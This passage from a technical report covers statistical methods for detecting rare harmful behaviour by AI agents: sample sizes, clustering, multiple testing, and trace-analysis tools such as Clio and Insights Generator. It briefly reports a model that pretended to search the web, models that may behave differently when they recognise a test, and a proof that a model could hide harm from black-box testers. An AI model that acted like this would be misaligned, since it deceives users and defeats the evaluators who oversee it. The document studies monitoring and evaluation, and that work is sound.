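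Much smaller correlations matter when the groups are large. Suppose each customer has 1,000 runs, and one customer in a hundred has a fault that makes 1% of its runs harmful, while the others have no harmful runs. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000 and ρ is only about 0.01, but the design effect is 11, so ten million runs are equivalent to about 900,000 independent ones. The 30 harmful runs in C would come from about three customers. Chance predicts one, and the probability of three or more is again about 8%, so the ten million runs no longer provide overwhelming evidence.

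Clustering also weakens the rule of three. If runs are independent, an ordinary context has a 5% chance of producing 30,000 runs without harm. If those runs come from 30 such customers, the chance rises to 74%, because probably none of the 30 has the fault.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one of them, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was only as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) had three models review the same 465 code changes. Pooling the reviews would triple the apparent sample but add much less information, because a change that is hard for one model to review tends to be hard for the others.

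Even unrelated tasks can be linked by a shared random seed. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, when all the cases in a run shared one seed, agent runs varied 1.7 times as much as they would have if the cases were independent. Giving each case its own seed removed the extra variation.

A developer can account for known groups by using clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, or by counting affected customers instead of harmful runs. Neither method will make a result reliable if it depends on three customers, and reading those customers' traces would be a better use of time. If the same customers have runs both inside and outside C, comparing the two within each customer removes the differences between customers, which may make the test more precise.

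### Ways to need fewer runs

Several methods reduce the 3.8 million runs needed for context C, but each relies on an extra assumption. The simplest is to pool C with similar contexts. For example, live database, web and payment servers could form one category. If ten contexts the size of C all have a tripled rate, the developer can test them together with 410,000 runs. If only C has the tripled rate, the category's risk ratio is 1.2 and the test needs 24 million runs. The developer therefore has to group contexts by what they have in common before looking at the harm.

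A hierarchical model gives each context its own rate but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the contexts together. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes this partial pooling as intermediate between treating all groups as identical and treating them as unrelated. Estimates move strongly towards the average for contexts with few runs and stay close to the context's own data for those with many.

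Suppose the risk ratios of different contexts average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A common version of the model, with a gamma distribution for the ratios, estimates a context's risk ratio as

(4 + harmful runs observed) / (4 + harmful runs expected).

For C, with 3 observed and 1.02 expected, the estimate is 1.4. With ten times the data, it rises to 2.4. A context with 1,000 harmless runs has an estimate of 0.98, which is more sensible than a ratio of zero or the rule of three's upper limit of 30. For AI benchmarks, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) similarly finds that a hierarchical model makes estimates more stable for tasks with few questions.

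Pooling assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes C from the other contexts. If the agent behaves the same in almost every context and much worse in one, the model will pull its estimate for that one towards the average and may hide the difference. Developers can check whether pooling helps by comparing the predictions of models with and without it on data not used to fit them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, used such a comparison to choose a model that pooled across the tasks.

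Oversampling means collecting more data from the rare context. If half of all runs took place in C, 150,000 in total would be enough. A developer can't make customers use live servers that often, but can create test runs in C. Relying on test runs assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.

Oversampling works better for deciding which existing runs to store and review. Of the 3.8 million runs, the developer could keep all 38,000 from C and a random tenth of the others, which cuts the total to about 410,000 with almost no loss of precision. The choice of which runs to keep must not depend on whether a run was harmful, and anyone who calculates an overall rate from the sample has to weight the two groups correctly.

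Finally, the developer can count near misses, such as blocked attempts to delete a database. If these happen in 20 of every 10,000 ordinary runs and are also three times as common in C, 190,000 runs are enough, so the existing million would do. This assumes that near misses rise and fall with actual harm. Kaur notes that medicine has the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for deaths or strokes. They are useful only if they predict the real outcome in the patients concerned.

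This assumption can fail completely. If test machines block dangerous commands and live servers don't, all the near misses will be on test machines and all the harm will be on live servers. Counting only blocked commands would then make live servers look safer. Counting every attempted deletion, blocked or not, avoids this mistake.

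## Searching when the relevant context is unknown

The sample sizes so far apply when the developer already suspects that live servers are the relevant context. Often nobody suspects any particular context. The relevant one may never have come up in testing, may be one of thousands the developer could check, or may be a combination nobody has thought to record.

### Meeting the context

Suppose each test run has a probability ε of taking place in the relevant context. The chance that m independent runs all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, reducing this chance to η takes about

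m = ln(1/η) / ε

runs. If the context turns up in 1 of every 10,000 test runs and the tester wants a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the formula gives about 30,000 runs.

A single test run in the relevant context is enough to reveal the failure only if that context triggers it every time. In the running example, 300 test runs would probably include at least one in C, but the tester would need about a million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful run in C.

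Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong such testing can go. Imagine two models that behave identically except in one context, where only the second is harmful. A tester who has one of them, without knowing which, tries to estimate its risk in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

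(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Here ε is the probability of the context in testing, δ is its probability in deployment, and m is the number of test runs. L is the difference between the average loss inside and outside the context, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the second model does harm every time in the context and never elsewhere, L is 1.

The bound follows from the chance (1 − ε)ᵐ that every test misses the context, in which case both models produce the same results. Their true risks differ by δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. With identical results, the tester picks the wrong side half the time, so the expected error is at least δL/4. This bound is cautious and could be twice as high, because any single estimate has an average error of at least δL/2 over the two models.

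For example, suppose the context makes up 1 in 10,000 test runs but a tenth of real use, and the second model always does harm there. The true risk is then 0% for the first model and 10% for the second. The bound is still 2.3 percentage points after 1,000 tests and falls to about 0.1 points after 30,000.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose makers barely tested it in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Anyone can think of testing in snow, so that gap is easy to close. The bound applies to a harder case, in which the tester has no idea what the context might be, cannot observe deployment, and gets no hint of the fault from any run outside the context. Srivastava acknowledges that typical trained models may not behave like this.

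The bound is also of little use when the dependence is weak. With δ = 1% and L = 2 in 10,000, it can't exceed 1 in 2 million, because such a context hardly affects the overall risk. A developer could estimate that risk almost perfectly without ever finding C.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help in the worst case either. Srivastava shows that if the harmful inputs are scattered at random, the probability that m tests find one is at most mε, however the tester chooses them. But in this construction the harmful inputs are just as rare in deployment as in testing, so the result does not cover the snow example. Real contexts are also usually less scattered, so a tester who sees something odd on one live server can run more tests on live servers.

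Developers can also use regularities in a model's test behaviour to forecast rare failures in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities in a sample rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast rare behaviours for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer can learn from such a forecast that harm is likely at scale, but must still find the contexts that produce it.

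Once the developer can observe deployment, each context appears in the data as often as it does in real use, and ε no longer matters. The million runs in the running example include 10,000 in C, but by then the harm has already happened.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to get some of this benefit before a model's release. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model and had the new model write the next response. The simulated deployment therefore contains ordinary contexts that nobody had to think of. Researchers still have to sample enough conversations and recognise misbehaviour in them.

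Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for an audit of real traffic to find it. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any that occurred at least ten times. The audit of about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new kind. At that sample size, the threshold was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. A behaviour that common would occur 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

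There is little evidence that the audit would detect everything it is supposed to. The evidence comes from one fairly common behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The audit would have found this behaviour before GPT-5.1 was released. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

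A search can also miss failures that are rare or that occur only in contexts missing from the data. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. Their main study also excluded business accounts, API customers and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A fault that affects only a bank's coding agent could not have appeared in that data, however large the sample.

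### Picking one context out of many

Suppose the developer now records 1,000 yes-or-no features of each of the million runs, such as "used a payment tool" or "started at night". Each feature is present in 1% of runs, and none is related to harm. A group of that size has an 8% chance of containing three or more harmful runs, so about 84 of the 1,000 features will look at least as bad as C did. A developer who reports the worst-looking feature will almost certainly be reporting a coincidence. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

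The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 features and a level of 5%, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.00005. The chance of any false positive in the whole search is then at most 5%, however much the features overlap. Williams and colleagues divided a 5% chance of error among ten possible new behaviours in the same way. For CrowdStrike's 121 configurations, the threshold would have been about 0.0004.

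In the ten-million-run version of the example, C's 30 harmful runs pass this test easily, with a p-value of about 4 in 10 million.

But if the developer also checks every pair of features, there are 499,500 tests and the threshold falls to 1 in 10 million. The same result no longer meets the threshold, although 32 harmful runs would have been enough. The number of runs needed therefore grows much more slowly than the number of tests. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a tripled rate in a context like C takes 3.8 million runs if it is the only candidate, about 12 million if it is one of 1,000 features, and about 18 million if it is one of all the pairs.

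The greater difficulty with pairs is that they are rare. If two unrelated features each appear in 1% of runs, both appear in only 1,000 of the ten million. Even if the rate of harm tripled in those 1,000 runs, most likely none of them would be harmful.

No correction can fix a p-value that was wrong to begin with. This one would be wrong if the 30 harmful runs came from only three customers.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the developer only wants a list of contexts to investigate. If nine of ten leads are real, wasting some time on the tenth is acceptable. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among those reported, counted as zero when there are none to report. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works as follows:

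1. Sort the L p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most q × r / L, where q is the false discovery rate the developer will accept.
3. Report the first r features, or none if no r qualifies.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, q = 10%, and the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.001. Its cutoff is 0.1 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.001, so if all larger p-values miss their own cutoffs, the developer reports ten features. Among 1,000 unrelated features, chance alone would produce about one p-value this low, so roughly one of the ten is probably false. With a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, the developer would have reported only features with p-values below 0.00005.

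The stricter standard makes more sense for a decision with serious consequences, such as withdrawing the agent from every live server, because an expected error rate of 10% across a list gives no assurance that any particular item on it is real.

### Confirming a finding on new runs

Both corrections require the developer to know how many features were candidates for testing, and often nobody does. An analyst might read twenty harmful traces, notice that several mention a payment system, and run one test on payment systems. This formally counts as one test, but the analyst would just as readily have noticed and tested any of a hundred other features.

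The developer can split the data into a discovery sample and a confirmation sample. They search the discovery sample in any way they like and write down a short list of candidates, then use the confirmation sample only to test that list. The correction for multiple testing then depends on the length of the list instead of the number of ideas tried during the search.

Suppose the developer divides the ten million runs in half and finds ten candidates in the first half, including C. The Bonferroni threshold for the second half is then 0.5%, which C meets if it has at least 13 harmful runs there. About 5 would be expected by chance. If C's rate of harmful runs is tripled, the expected number is 15, and C meets the threshold about 73% of the time. The drawback is that only half of the data counts towards the final test.

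The confirmation sample also gives a less biased estimate of the size of an effect. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested whether 34 properties of questions were associated with errors by Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents. For 20 of the properties, error rates in the discovery sample differed by at least 10 percentage points between questions with and without the property. One of these differences was 36 points in the discovery sample, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.008, but only 5 points in the confirmation sample.

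Selection can exaggerate real effects too. Repantis and colleagues wrote a second set of questions about tables, some of which required three lookups instead of one. The extra lookups did make the questions harder, but the difference in error rates was 67 percentage points in the discovery sample and 48 in the other sample. A search tends to select properties whose effects were inflated by chance in the discovery sample, so the developer should report the figure from the other sample.

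Failing to confirm a pattern is weak evidence against it when samples are small. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits the same size as their own, with one planted pattern. Differences of 5 to 15 points passed both stages less than 10% of the time, and the method became reliable only at differences of 36 points or more. Their confirmation rule also required a difference of at least 10 points. That rule would reject every rare harm in the coding agent, since C raises the rate by only 0.02 points.

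How the developer splits the data also matters. If the developer assigns runs to the two halves at random, one customer's broken script will cause harmful runs in both, and a coincidental pattern will seem to be confirmed in the second. Keeping all of a customer's runs in the same half avoids this. The developer could instead use later runs as the confirmation sample, which also tests whether the pattern lasts, but an update to the agent between the two samples could make a real pattern disappear.

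Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often language models report false patterns when they both conduct the search and decide what counts as a finding. The models searched other models' outputs for patterns, such as dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English. Between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

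Madras and colleagues then used half of the queries for the search and the other half to test its results. This lowered the false discovery rate to around their target of 10%, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. They had no list of true patterns to check against, so they estimated these rates by trying to reproduce each finding with 100 new queries. That is enough to check the length of a recipe, but far too few to measure harm as rare as the coding agent's.

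Their tests used e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is like the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to end up with more than $1, so a large sum is evidence against it. With 1,000 candidate patterns and a false discovery rate limit of 10%, the procedure can report a single pattern if its e-value is at least 10,000, or ten patterns if each has an e-value of at least 1,000.

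E-values suit agent monitoring because deployment contexts overlap heavily, and the guarantee holds however the features depend on each other, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg needs some limits on this dependence. The developer can also multiply the e-values from successive batches of new runs to keep collecting evidence on a promising context.

### Combinations with no effect in their parts

Everything so far assumes that the right feature is on the list. Consider an agent that does harm when its instructions don't match the machine it is working on. With instructions for a test machine, it deletes files freely, which is harmful on a live server. With instructions for a live server, it is harmful on a test machine, because it goes looking for the live data it expects. Suppose each kind of instruction and each kind of machine makes up half of a million runs, independently of each other, and the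 harmful runs are as follows:

| | Live server | Test machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a live server | 0 of 250,000 | 50 of 250,000 | 50 of 500,000 |
| Instructions for a test machine | 50 of 250,000 | 0 of 250,000 | 50 of 500,000 |
| Total | 50 of 500,000 | 50 of 500,000 | 100 of 1,000,000 |

The rate of harm is 2 in 10,000 when the instructions and machine disagree and zero when they agree. It averages 1 in 10,000 for each kind of machine and each kind of instructions, so a developer who tests one feature at a time will find no difference, even with a billion runs. Looking at both features together makes the pattern obvious. Logicians call it an exclusive or, meaning that exactly one of two conditions has to hold.

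In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the same example for discrimination. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women treats the sexes equally and the races equally but rejects every black woman.

Testing pairs would find both of these, but a pattern can involve more than two features. If harm occurs only when an odd number of three conditions hold, and each condition holds independently in half of the runs, no single condition and no pair shows any effect. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million sets of three to test.

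Kearns and colleagues show that sample size is a minor problem here. With d yes-or-no attributes, the data needed to estimate the rate in all 2ᵈ groups within a given margin of error grows only in proportion to d. Computation is the harder problem, because they prove that finding a badly treated group is, in the worst case, as hard as some learning problems that probably have no efficient solution. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, though, and Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit a classifier for groups defined by 18 attributes in a real crime data set.

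They also warn against allowing every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassifies if they can be defined as a group afterwards. Similarly, "the runs in which the agent did harm" is a context with a harm rate of 100%, and a sufficiently long description could pick out exactly those runs. A developer therefore has to limit the descriptions in advance or confirm them on new runs.

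The relevant feature may have no name. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote harmful queries in 25 ways without changing their meaning. The probability of a harmful answer could differ by several orders of magnitude between versions. A label such as "asks about the database" would be the same for every version of a query, so counting failures by that label would not reveal the difference. The methods that Repantis and colleagues tested can only assess features that somebody has proposed.

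Someone who wants to hide a dependence can go further than these examples. Srivastava proves, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that a model could be harmful in every real run while no tester with realistic computing power could tell it from a safe one by its outputs. The obstacle is computational, so running more tests would not remove it. The result applies to testers who lack information available in deployment. A monitor with access to the consequences of the real runs would detect the harm at once.

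Dependences that arise by accident may be easier to find than this exact exclusive or. A different mix of runs can make a single feature informative. Suppose only a tenth of the runs in the table took place on live servers, with everything else unchanged. Runs with instructions for a live server would then have a harm rate of 1.8 in 10,000, and the others 0.2, so testing instructions alone would reveal a ninefold difference. Single features can also show an effect if one mismatch is more dangerous than the other. If all 100 harmful runs had occurred on live servers with instructions for a test machine, both features would show a strong effect on their own.

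Geneticists face the same problem when they search for combinations of genes that cause disease. *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* confirms that joint tests can find purely combined effects, which tests of one gene location at a time can't. According to *GAMETES*, a method for simulating such effects, a combination should be easier to find if one of its genes has some effect alone, because that gene can guide the search. *Interaction models matter* reports that geneticists commonly consider exclusive-or (XOR) interactions biologically implausible, with some exceptions.

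There is no comparable body of evidence for AI agents. The known examples mostly involve a single recognisable feature, such as a very long run or a system prompt that asks for a Python string. This is encouraging, but researchers usually test single features, so they would be less likely to find a dependence that appears only in combinations. A sensible search starts with single features, then tests pairs that include any feature with a suspicious result, and uses the rest of the budget on pairs that someone has a reason to suspect, such as instructions and the machine they were written for.

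## Finding patterns in collections of traces

A search that starts with single features needs a list of them, which will omit any that nobody has thought of. Researchers have therefore built programs that analyze large collections of traces and propose patterns. Some require information about which runs went wrong, others require information about the context, and a few require neither. The patterns they propose are leads, and how strong they are as evidence depends on whether the program compared rates or only collected examples.

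### Groups of inputs where a model fails

An image classifier can be accurate overall and still fail on, say, photographs taken at night. Machine learning researchers call a group of inputs with a shared property a slice. *Domino* (2022) defines when a model does badly on one. Let S = 1 for inputs in the slice and 0 for the others, let m measure performance, and let ε be a margin that the user chooses. The model does badly on the slice if

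E[m | S = 1] < E[m | S = 0] − ε,

that is, if its average performance inside the slice is worse than outside by more than ε. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares the slice with the whole population instead. For a rare context this makes almost no difference, but for a common one it does. If half of all runs took place in C and C tripled the rate of harm, the rate in C would be 3 times the rate outside it but only 1.5 times the overall rate.

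When the context is already recorded in columns of the data, a program can try each column and then combinations of columns. This is called subgroup discovery, and the fairness audit by Kearns and colleagues worked this way. Slice discovery is for data without such columns, and it doesn't require anyone to guess the groups beforehand. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) defines a slice discovery algorithm as one that takes a trained model and a set of labelled images and returns slices. Each slice should be a coherent group on which the model is less accurate than on the full set.

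A typical algorithm first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar content. It then looks for groups of similar inputs where errors are common, often by clustering the embeddings. A person or another model examines each group and describes what its inputs have in common. The same procedure could work on agent traces if a monitor had labelled each run as harmful or harmless.

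*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that the slices an algorithm finds can be misleading, because a model that fails on such a slice often does no worse than usual across all the inputs that fit the slice's description. Suppose the algorithm returns 40 traces in which the agent used a payment tool, and 30 of them are failures. The algorithm chose those traces partly because they were failures, so the 75% failure rate is weak evidence about payment tools in general. The developer may have 2,000 other runs with the same tool in which the agent failed no more often than elsewhere. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, takes a description such as "uses a payment tool" and looks for every example that fits, so that the developer can measure the failure rate on the complete slice.

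This framework is poorly suited to rare harm. Three harmful runs are too few to form a region of their own, and they may have little in common besides the live server. A margin of a few percentage points, which would be sensible for an image classifier, is also too large here, because C raises the rate of harm by only 0.02 percentage points.

### Clustering conversations without reading them

A company that has no harm labels can still ask what its users and models are doing. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. It processes conversations as follows:

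1. A model notes certain attributes of each conversation, called facets, such as the task or the language. A program computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns one facet, usually the task, into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then divides the conversations into k clusters by assigning each one to the nearest of k centres.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
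4. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad categories down to thousands of specific ones.
5. An analyst explores the result on a map and can colour the clusters by any other facet.

Clio protects privacy in several ways. Its models have instructions to leave out private details, it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for broad topics, but the test did not measure whether Clio would find a topic that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000.

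The last step can reveal contextual correlates. Tamkin and colleagues calculated how common each language was within a cluster relative to its share of the whole sample, and found, for example, that conversations in Japanese were more likely to concern elder care. By Bayes' rule,

P(language | cluster) / P(language) = P(cluster | language) / P(cluster).

If the cluster consisted of harmful runs and the language were a deployment context, the right-hand side would be the rate of harm in that context divided by the overall rate. The comparison doesn't require a prior hypothesis about which languages matter. To measure harm this way, the cluster must contain only harmful runs, but clusters formed by task usually mix harmful and harmless ones.

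Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit when it uses Clio for safety, and a small number of authorised staff can link results to accounts. In one case, Clio grouped many conversations containing requests for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but they came from a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model score each conversation for concerning behaviour, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Mismatches were often classifier errors, such as missing explicit content in translations or wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In two clusters of extreme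 or unconstrained fiction, the classifiers flagged 60% and 31% of conversations.

If every conversation in both fiction clusters had broken the rules, counting flags would have made one cluster look almost twice as bad as the other. The evidence suggests that clustering is a low-effort way to find contexts where a monitor misses more violations, but it is not conclusive because Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's concern score as the truth.

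### Clio's successors

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and used it on agents as well as chats, including in its study of agent autonomy. In 2026, Anthropic let a group at Stanford, a group at Oxford, and METR design their own studies with it. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai or Claude Code. A researcher supplies a question about the conversations, such as what kind of guidance the user wants, and Claude answers it for each conversation. The researcher sees only categories and the share of conversations in each.

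This makes it possible to ask about harm directly, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly phrased question can produce misleading categories, and that these are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups practised on WildChat, a public set of conversations with more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's conversations.

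Clio's privacy protections work in tests but come with no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that private details can leak despite all its layers of protection. An outside audit of Anthropic's pilot found no such leak, though Annamalai and colleagues consider the audit's assumptions too mild.

Google's alternative, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), has a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much the presence of any single conversation can change the probability of any output. Urania clusters the conversations under this constraint and describes each cluster by keywords. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), also from Google, added multiple-choice questions about each conversation and released only the totals, under the same guarantee. It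 also reports that evaluators had preferred Urania's summaries to those of a pipeline without the guarantee. Privacy therefore need not make broad summaries worse, though this conclusion does not extend to rare contexts.

### What aggregation hides

Suppose an outside researcher gets 250,000 runs of the coding agent through a tool like Anthropic Insights. About 2,500 of them would be in context C, and most likely none or one of those would be harmful. About 26 of the 250,000 runs would be harmful. If the tool put all 26 in one cluster and discarded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, an example threshold given by Annamalai and colleagues, the researcher would never learn that the agent does harm.

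It would take about 490,000 runs to get a cluster of 50 harmful ones, and about 17 million to get 50 harmful ones from C alone. A better approach is to make C the cluster, since its 10,000 runs exceed any reasonable minimum cluster size, and report the percentage of them that are harmful. The tool would need to report at least two decimal places, because the rates are 0.03% in C and 0.01% in the rest, which both round to 0.0% with one decimal place. The researcher would also need the counts, because 0.03% could be 3 harmful runs or 300.

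Differential privacy deliberately obscures small counts. A common method adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to each count, where ε here measures the strictness of the privacy guarantee and smaller values are stricter. With ε = 1, the noise is about 1.4 runs, which makes it hard for a developer to tell 3 harmful runs from 1 but hardly affects a comparison of 30 with 10. The noise is that small only if the guarantee covers one conversation at a time. To hide whether a customer with 1,000 runs is in the data, the same method would need up to 1,000 times as much noise, which would be too much for either comparison.

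Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A developer can lower the thresholds for its own safety staff, as Anthropic does, but the bank, an auditor or a university usually gets the aggregated version.

### Comparing two groups of traces

Clustering groups similar traces but does not show which clusters deserve attention. *Hodoscope* (2026) addresses this by comparing traces from at least two groups, such as a new model and an established one, or the same agent under two task conditions. It maps the agents' behaviour in two dimensions and highlights the regions where one group is denser than the other. A person then looks at examples from those regions and judges whether the behaviour is harmful.

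Slice discovery starts with failures and looks for what they share. Hodoscope instead compares groups of traces to find behaviour that differs between them, so it needs no harm labels and can find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined. However, somebody must choose the groups. Without a comparison group, the method can only pick a varied sample of traces, which is still better than random sampling but can be much less efficient than comparing groups. The comparison doesn't help find misbehaviour that is equally common in every group, and misbehaviour that occurs in very few traces may not form a visible cluster.

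In the running example, a developer could compare runs on live servers with runs on test machines. The map would probably show many differences, because people use the two for different jobs, and nearly all of these differences would be harmless. The three harmful runs would be only three of 10,000 points. Hodoscope is better suited to finding frequent behavior, such as a new model cheating on a tenth of its tasks.

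A developer who has labels can combine them with the clusters. OpenAI demonstrates this in a tutorial with synthetic traces from a group of agents that handle orders for electric cars. Each run has a saved label for problems such as a missed review or the wrong choice of specialist agent. The program turns each trace into a short document, clusters the documents into recurring patterns, and breaks the patterns down by metadata such as the type of order. By default, a cluster must contain at least 24 traces.

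The program analyses only runs that left a complete trace, so it excludes any run that crashes before the system finishes writing one. This is harmless if crashes are equally common for all types of order. But if supplier substitutions crash the system more often than ordinary orders do, substitutions will look safer than they are.

### Proposing patterns from samples and testing them on every trace

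*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, describes a system in which language models carry out the whole investigation. The system takes a collection of traces and a question, such as what recurring errors the agent makes, and produces a report in plain language. Labels of success or failure and other metadata are optional.

The system consists of three kinds of agents. Scouts read a sample, typically 50 to 200 traces, and propose hypotheses. An Orchestrator decides which hypotheses to pursue. An Investigator then tests one hypothesis by having a cheaper model extract the relevant feature from the traces and using ordinary code to compare how often the feature occurs in successful and failed runs. It labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Only confirmed findings go into the report, each with its frequency and a list of supporting traces.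 According to the paper, Investigators test every trace, although their instructions also allow a large representative subset.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, 94 of 112 incorrect runs that used Python (84%) contained a "silent computation failure", in which the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. This finding may help someone improve the agent, but it isn't a contextual correlate. The 84% is the share of failures that have the pattern, whereas a correlate concerns how often runs in a given context fail. The wrong mathematical model is also part of the failure rather than the context, because the agent produced it.

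A blog post about the system, also titled *Insights Generator*, has the same difficulty. Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026) report that the agent declared the task completed in 50 of 51 failed runs on one benchmark. This shows that the agent's own verdict won't catch failures. To learn whether declaring success is associated with failure, one would also need the figure for successful runs, which may be just as high.

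Some findings do link a feature of the task to the outcome. In the paper's 296 runs on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the agent passed about 27% of tasks that involved individual cells and 76% of those that involved whole sheets. The failure rates are therefore about 73% and 24%, which gives a risk ratio of about 3, as in the running example. Here, 296 runs are enough to detect it because failure is so common.

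The post's most interesting example is a group of 17 spreadsheet runs in which the agent changed a particular Excel setting to fix a problem. All 17 failed, though each attempt looked reasonable on its own. If 58% of runs fail, as in the paper's SpreadsheetBench data, 17 unrelated runs would all fail about 1 time in 11,000. If the agent tried this fix only on cell tasks, which fail 73% of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 200. A system that tries many hypotheses will find some coincidences that unlikely, so the pattern needs to be tested on new runs.

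Insights Generator does not provide that test, because its Investigators check each hypothesis on a set of traces that includes the Scout's sample. With only 250 traces in the collection, a sample of 50 to 200 is 20% to 80% of the data, so a pattern that appeared in the sample by chance will often look confirmed.

### How well Insights Generator works

Manglik and colleagues mostly tested whether the reports help people repair an agent. Professional software engineers received one of two reports and tried to improve the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and code around the model. The competing report came from Claude Code with subagents, which had the same division of roles but no shared table of traces. In a separate experiment, a coding agent made the changes instead, and in some trials it received no report. APEX-Agents, the harder benchmark, consists of long tasks in law, banking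 and consulting.

| Who made the changes | Benchmark | Unmodified | No report | Claude Code report | Insights Generator report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | SpreadsheetBench | 27.0% | Not tested | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Engineers | APEX-Agents | 19.4% | Not tested | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Coding agent | SpreadsheetBench | 41% to 44% | 78% | 79% | 84% |
| Coding agent | APEX-Agents, best round | 21% | 24% | 22% | 29% |

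The first row shows the main result, and the difference between the two reports was statistically significant (p = 0.016). But each group had only six engineers, and everyone in a group had the same report. The experiment therefore compared one report with another, and a second report from the same system might have done better or worse. The experiment also had no group of engineers without a report. When the coding agent worked without one on the same benchmark, it still achieved most of the improvement.

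Language models also compared the reports in pairs. Insights Generator won 76% of its comparisons on SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam, while the next-best system won 61%. Twelve human experts rated individual findings, and the average scores were nearly the same, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, but the experts agreed poorly with each other.

The paper's statistical baselines are the most relevant comparison for contextual correlates. One of them ran significance tests, corrected for multiple testing, on 40 to 60 features of the traces and looked for subgroups where failures were concentrated. It cost about ten cents or less per report, while Insights Generator cost $17 to $174. The four baselines lost all 48 of their comparisons with Insights Generator, but the judges were asked which report an engineer would find more useful for fixing the agent, and a table of failure rates explains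 very little. Nobody tested which system was better at finding real dependences. If the context is already recorded as a column in the data, the cheaper statistical baseline is the obvious place to start.

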